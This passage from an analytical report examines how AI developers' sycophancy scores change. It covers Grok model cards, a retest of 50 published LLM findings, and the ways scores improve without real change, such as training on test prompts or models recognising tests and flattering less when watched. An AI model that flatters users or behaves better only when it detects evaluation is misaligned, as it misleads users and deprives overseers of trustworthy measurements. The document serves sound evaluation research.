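| Answers differently to users with opposite beliefs | 0.36 | Not published | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Validates a user's delusions | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 | Not published |

The score that had attracted the bad publicity improved greatly, but the score on the test of opposite beliefs, which xAI built from real conversations, barely changed. In one example from that test, a user asks about UFO sightings and says either that aliens are real or that they are not. Across the whole test, Grok 4.20 still gave substantially different answers to users with opposite beliefs in more than a third of cases.

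These results could mean that xAI concentrated on the test that journalists had written about. But the delusion score also improved, though xAI had not published that score with Grok 4.1. Training a model to correct factual errors could help with delusions without affecting how it discusses matters of opinion. xAI did not report how many conversations it used to test opposite beliefs, so outsiders cannot tell whether that test could have detected a modest improvement.

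xAI left Grok 4.1 out of the main sycophancy comparison in the new card, although it included the model in the delusion results. Including it would have shown a larger improvement, but would also have drawn attention to the earlier failure.

xAI kept publishing sycophancy scores after the bad publicity. It reported more tests in April than in November, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, for a later model in the series, also has a section on sycophancy. Any fear of embarrassment was not strong enough in this case to prevent the release or later disclosure.

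### Which published problems disappeared

If publicity improved behaviour, well-known problems might fade from later models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Stanford researchers Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models. For each finding, they ran the same test on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026.

For each finding, the study fitted a trend to show how the effect changed with a model's release date. It then divided the effect's estimated strength on 30 September 2026 by its strength in the original paper. A ratio of 1 meant the effect was as strong as before, and 0 meant it had gone. The study called a finding expired if the ratio was 0.2 or less.

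| Result | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Inventing references, miscounting letters, abandoning correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Some social biases, failures on questions that need two steps |
| Persisted | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Praise that follows a user's preference, AI judges favouring their own work, uneven random numbers |

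Gubailovsky covered the study in the Russian magazine TechInsider under a headline that translates as "AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more". The claim about flattery is true of one kind, in which the model's praise follows what the user already likes. But six of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception had expired, so the study does not show that sycophancy as a whole is growing.

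A finding that no longer holds on the original test can still hold on a harder one. Newer models mostly no longer abandon correct answers in the original test, but the models that Tang and colleagues tested usually gave in when a user kept arguing. Developers may have fixed only the version of the problem that researchers first described.

#### Incentives or difficulty

Developers might leave a problem in place because it earns them money or because they don't know how to fix it. The two explanations often lead to the same prediction. Invented references annoy customers and are easy to check, so developers have the motive and the means to remove them. Customers may enjoy praise that matches their own opinion, and there is no correct answer to check it against, so such praise should last under either explanation.

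The bias in how models pick random numbers is more informative. Developers can easily check for it, and it is unlikely to attract customers, but it grew. A problem can therefore persist without earning the developer anything, perhaps because nobody cares enough to fix it. By contrast, developers have strong commercial reasons to improve reasoning, and failures on two-step questions became less common but did not disappear, which suggests that they are hard to fix.

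Praise that follows the user's preference is easy to measure. A developer could show the model the same essay twice, once from a user who likes it and once from a user who dislikes it, and reward the model for giving both the same assessment. A lack of ways to measure this behaviour therefore does not explain why it grew. Developers may still struggle to remove it without making their models colder, as Anthropic's experience with Sonnet 5 suggests.

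The growth of this kind of praise fits the incentive explanation slightly better, since users enjoy it and developers can measure it. But this is only one of 50 findings, and Queen and Zou did not examine what developers had tried to fix. A better test would be to compare the behaviour of models trained with and without users' ratings.

The study also cannot show that publication made the other problems disappear, because Queen and Zou retested only published findings and had no unpublished problems for comparison. Better models would probably have learned to count letters even if nobody had written a paper about the problem.

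### How a score can improve without the behaviour

A developer can improve a score by training the model on cases like those in the test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes experiments in which older Claude models trained this way did better on the test, but not on separate audits. Teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas was more useful, because it also reduced the model's own misbehaviour in fictional dilemmas that were quite different from the training. The experiments covered misbehaviour other than flattery, but a developer could make the same mistake with a sycophancy test.

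A tester can detect this by keeping some of the prompts private. Suppose a chatbot flatters users on 40% of 200 public prompts and 40% of 200 similar private ones. The next version does so on 10% of the public prompts and 34% of the private ones. The public score improved by 30 percentage points, but the six-point improvement on the private prompts could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 on the public part of MASK, not the private part. The company states that its alignment tests do not share prompts, tools or detailed scenarios with its training, except where it notes otherwise. This makes direct training on the test less likely. But the model's training data could still have included the public questions from the web, so a result on the private part would have been more convincing.

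#### Choosing a favourable measure

Developers can also choose a test that misses the flattery their models still produce. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Rajtmajer, 2026) compared seven models' judgments of the same Reddit post when it was presented as someone else's story and as the user's own. The models softened or withheld criticism of the user, particularly if the user seemed lonely or distressed. They often did this by becoming non-committal rather than by agreeing.

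A sycophancy test that counts only agreement would score a non-committal reply as a success. If a developer trained its chatbot to answer "that's a difficult decision" instead of "that's a great plan", the score would improve, but the chatbot would still not tell a user that their plan counts the same revenue twice.

A developer can also get a better score by testing its model without memory. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) used two weeks of real interactions from 38 people and found that stored user profiles were associated with the largest increases in agreement, including a 45% increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

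#### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can make a model appear to improve when only its ability to recognise tests has changed. Suppose a chatbot flatters real users in 30% of its replies but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40% of the test conversations, its score will be 0.6 × 30% = 18%. If a later version flatters real users just as often but recognises 70% of the test conversations, its published score will halve to 9%.

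Private prompts do not solve this problem, because a model can recognise an artificial conversation that it has never seen. In about 6% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, mostly in the most extreme scenarios, Sonnet 5 mentioned that it might be in a test. If the model avoided flattery only in those cases, a true flattery rate of 30% would be measured as about 28%. But Anthropic's other measurements suggest the model can recognise tests more often than it mentions them.

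For these measurements, Anthropic looked for signs of awareness of being tested in the model's internal activity, and also asked the model how likely each transcript was to be from a test. It compared the results for audit transcripts with those for real coding sessions by its staff. Both methods could distinguish completely invented conversations from real sessions. Only the model's ratings could distinguish real sessions from audits built from them, and only to some extent.

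Anthropic concludes that using real transcripts makes tests more realistic, and that models' awareness of being tested has so far had only modest effects on their behaviour. The comparison used coding sessions, so it provides little evidence about whether a model would recognise an invented user asking for relationship advice. Developers can test this more directly by measuring sycophancy in real conversations, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.

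#### Changing the test

Testers can also write new prompts for each round. *Low-Cost Assays* recommends using fresh scenes alongside fixed ones. The fixed scenes let readers compare models over time, and the fresh ones help show whether an improvement extends beyond prompts that may have entered the training data.

New prompts may be easier than the old ones, so the tester should also give them to the previous model. If the previous model flatters users on 40% of the old prompts and 25% of the new ones, a score of 25% for the new model on the new prompts shows no improvement. The tester has to make this comparison before the developer withdraws the previous model.

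Testers can also use a simulated user that adapts to the model's replies, so that a developer cannot train its model on the exact conversation. In an experiment by Tang and colleagues, such a user led models to abandon the truth more often than a prewritten script did. But each model faces a slightly different test, so testers need more conversations to compare models fairly.

### Publicity, scandal and better training

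Most of the documented improvements had several possible causes. The table shows whether a comparable score for the older model was already public, and what else might have led the developer to act.

| Improvement | Older score already public? | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o (August 2025) | No; OpenAI published both scores together | The April scandal and training against sycophancy |
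| GPT-5 handled emotional reliance better (October 2025) | No; OpenAI published both scores together | Reports of harm, a lawsuit and advice from mental health experts |
| Grok 4.20 accepted fewer wrong answers than Grok 4.1 (April 2026) | Yes, for five months | Bad press, pressure from state attorneys general on the industry and new training |

Neither of OpenAI's improvements can have been a response to a bad score it had already published. It improved GPT-5 in response to complaints about GPT-4o, and published its first sycophancy figures once it had a better model. Lawsuits probably had little influence on that improvement, because the Raines sued after GPT-5's launch. They could have influenced the October update, for which OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI estimated that this work reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%.

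An expected score can influence a developer before it is published. OpenAI may have worked harder to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5 because it planned to report the result. But it had promised to fix the problem after a very public failure, so it had good reason to act even without a score.

Grok is better evidence for the effect of publication, because the bad score came before the improvement. But xAI was training Grok 4.1 against sycophancy before the criticism began, and might have improved the next version anyway. Journalists also tried the model themselves, and readers could tell from Gizmodo's examples, without the score, that Grok was sycophantic.

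An evaluator could run an experiment to separate the effect of publishing results from that of reporting them privately to developers. It could test several companies' models for 20 undesirable behaviours, then randomly choose ten behaviours whose results it would publish and send the other results only to the developers. When the next models came out, it would repeat all 20 tests with new prompts. If the rates of the behaviours with published results fell by an average of 12 percentage points and the rates of the others by seven, publicity would account for about five points of the improvement. Adding a third group of behaviours, with results withheld from the developers until the end, would show how much the private reports had helped.

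This experiment would delay some warnings to users, so the evaluator would have to exclude any behaviour that posed an immediate danger. The experiment would also need enough behaviours and models to rule out chance. Developers could guess which other behaviours the evaluator was testing and improve those too, which would make publication look less effective than it was.
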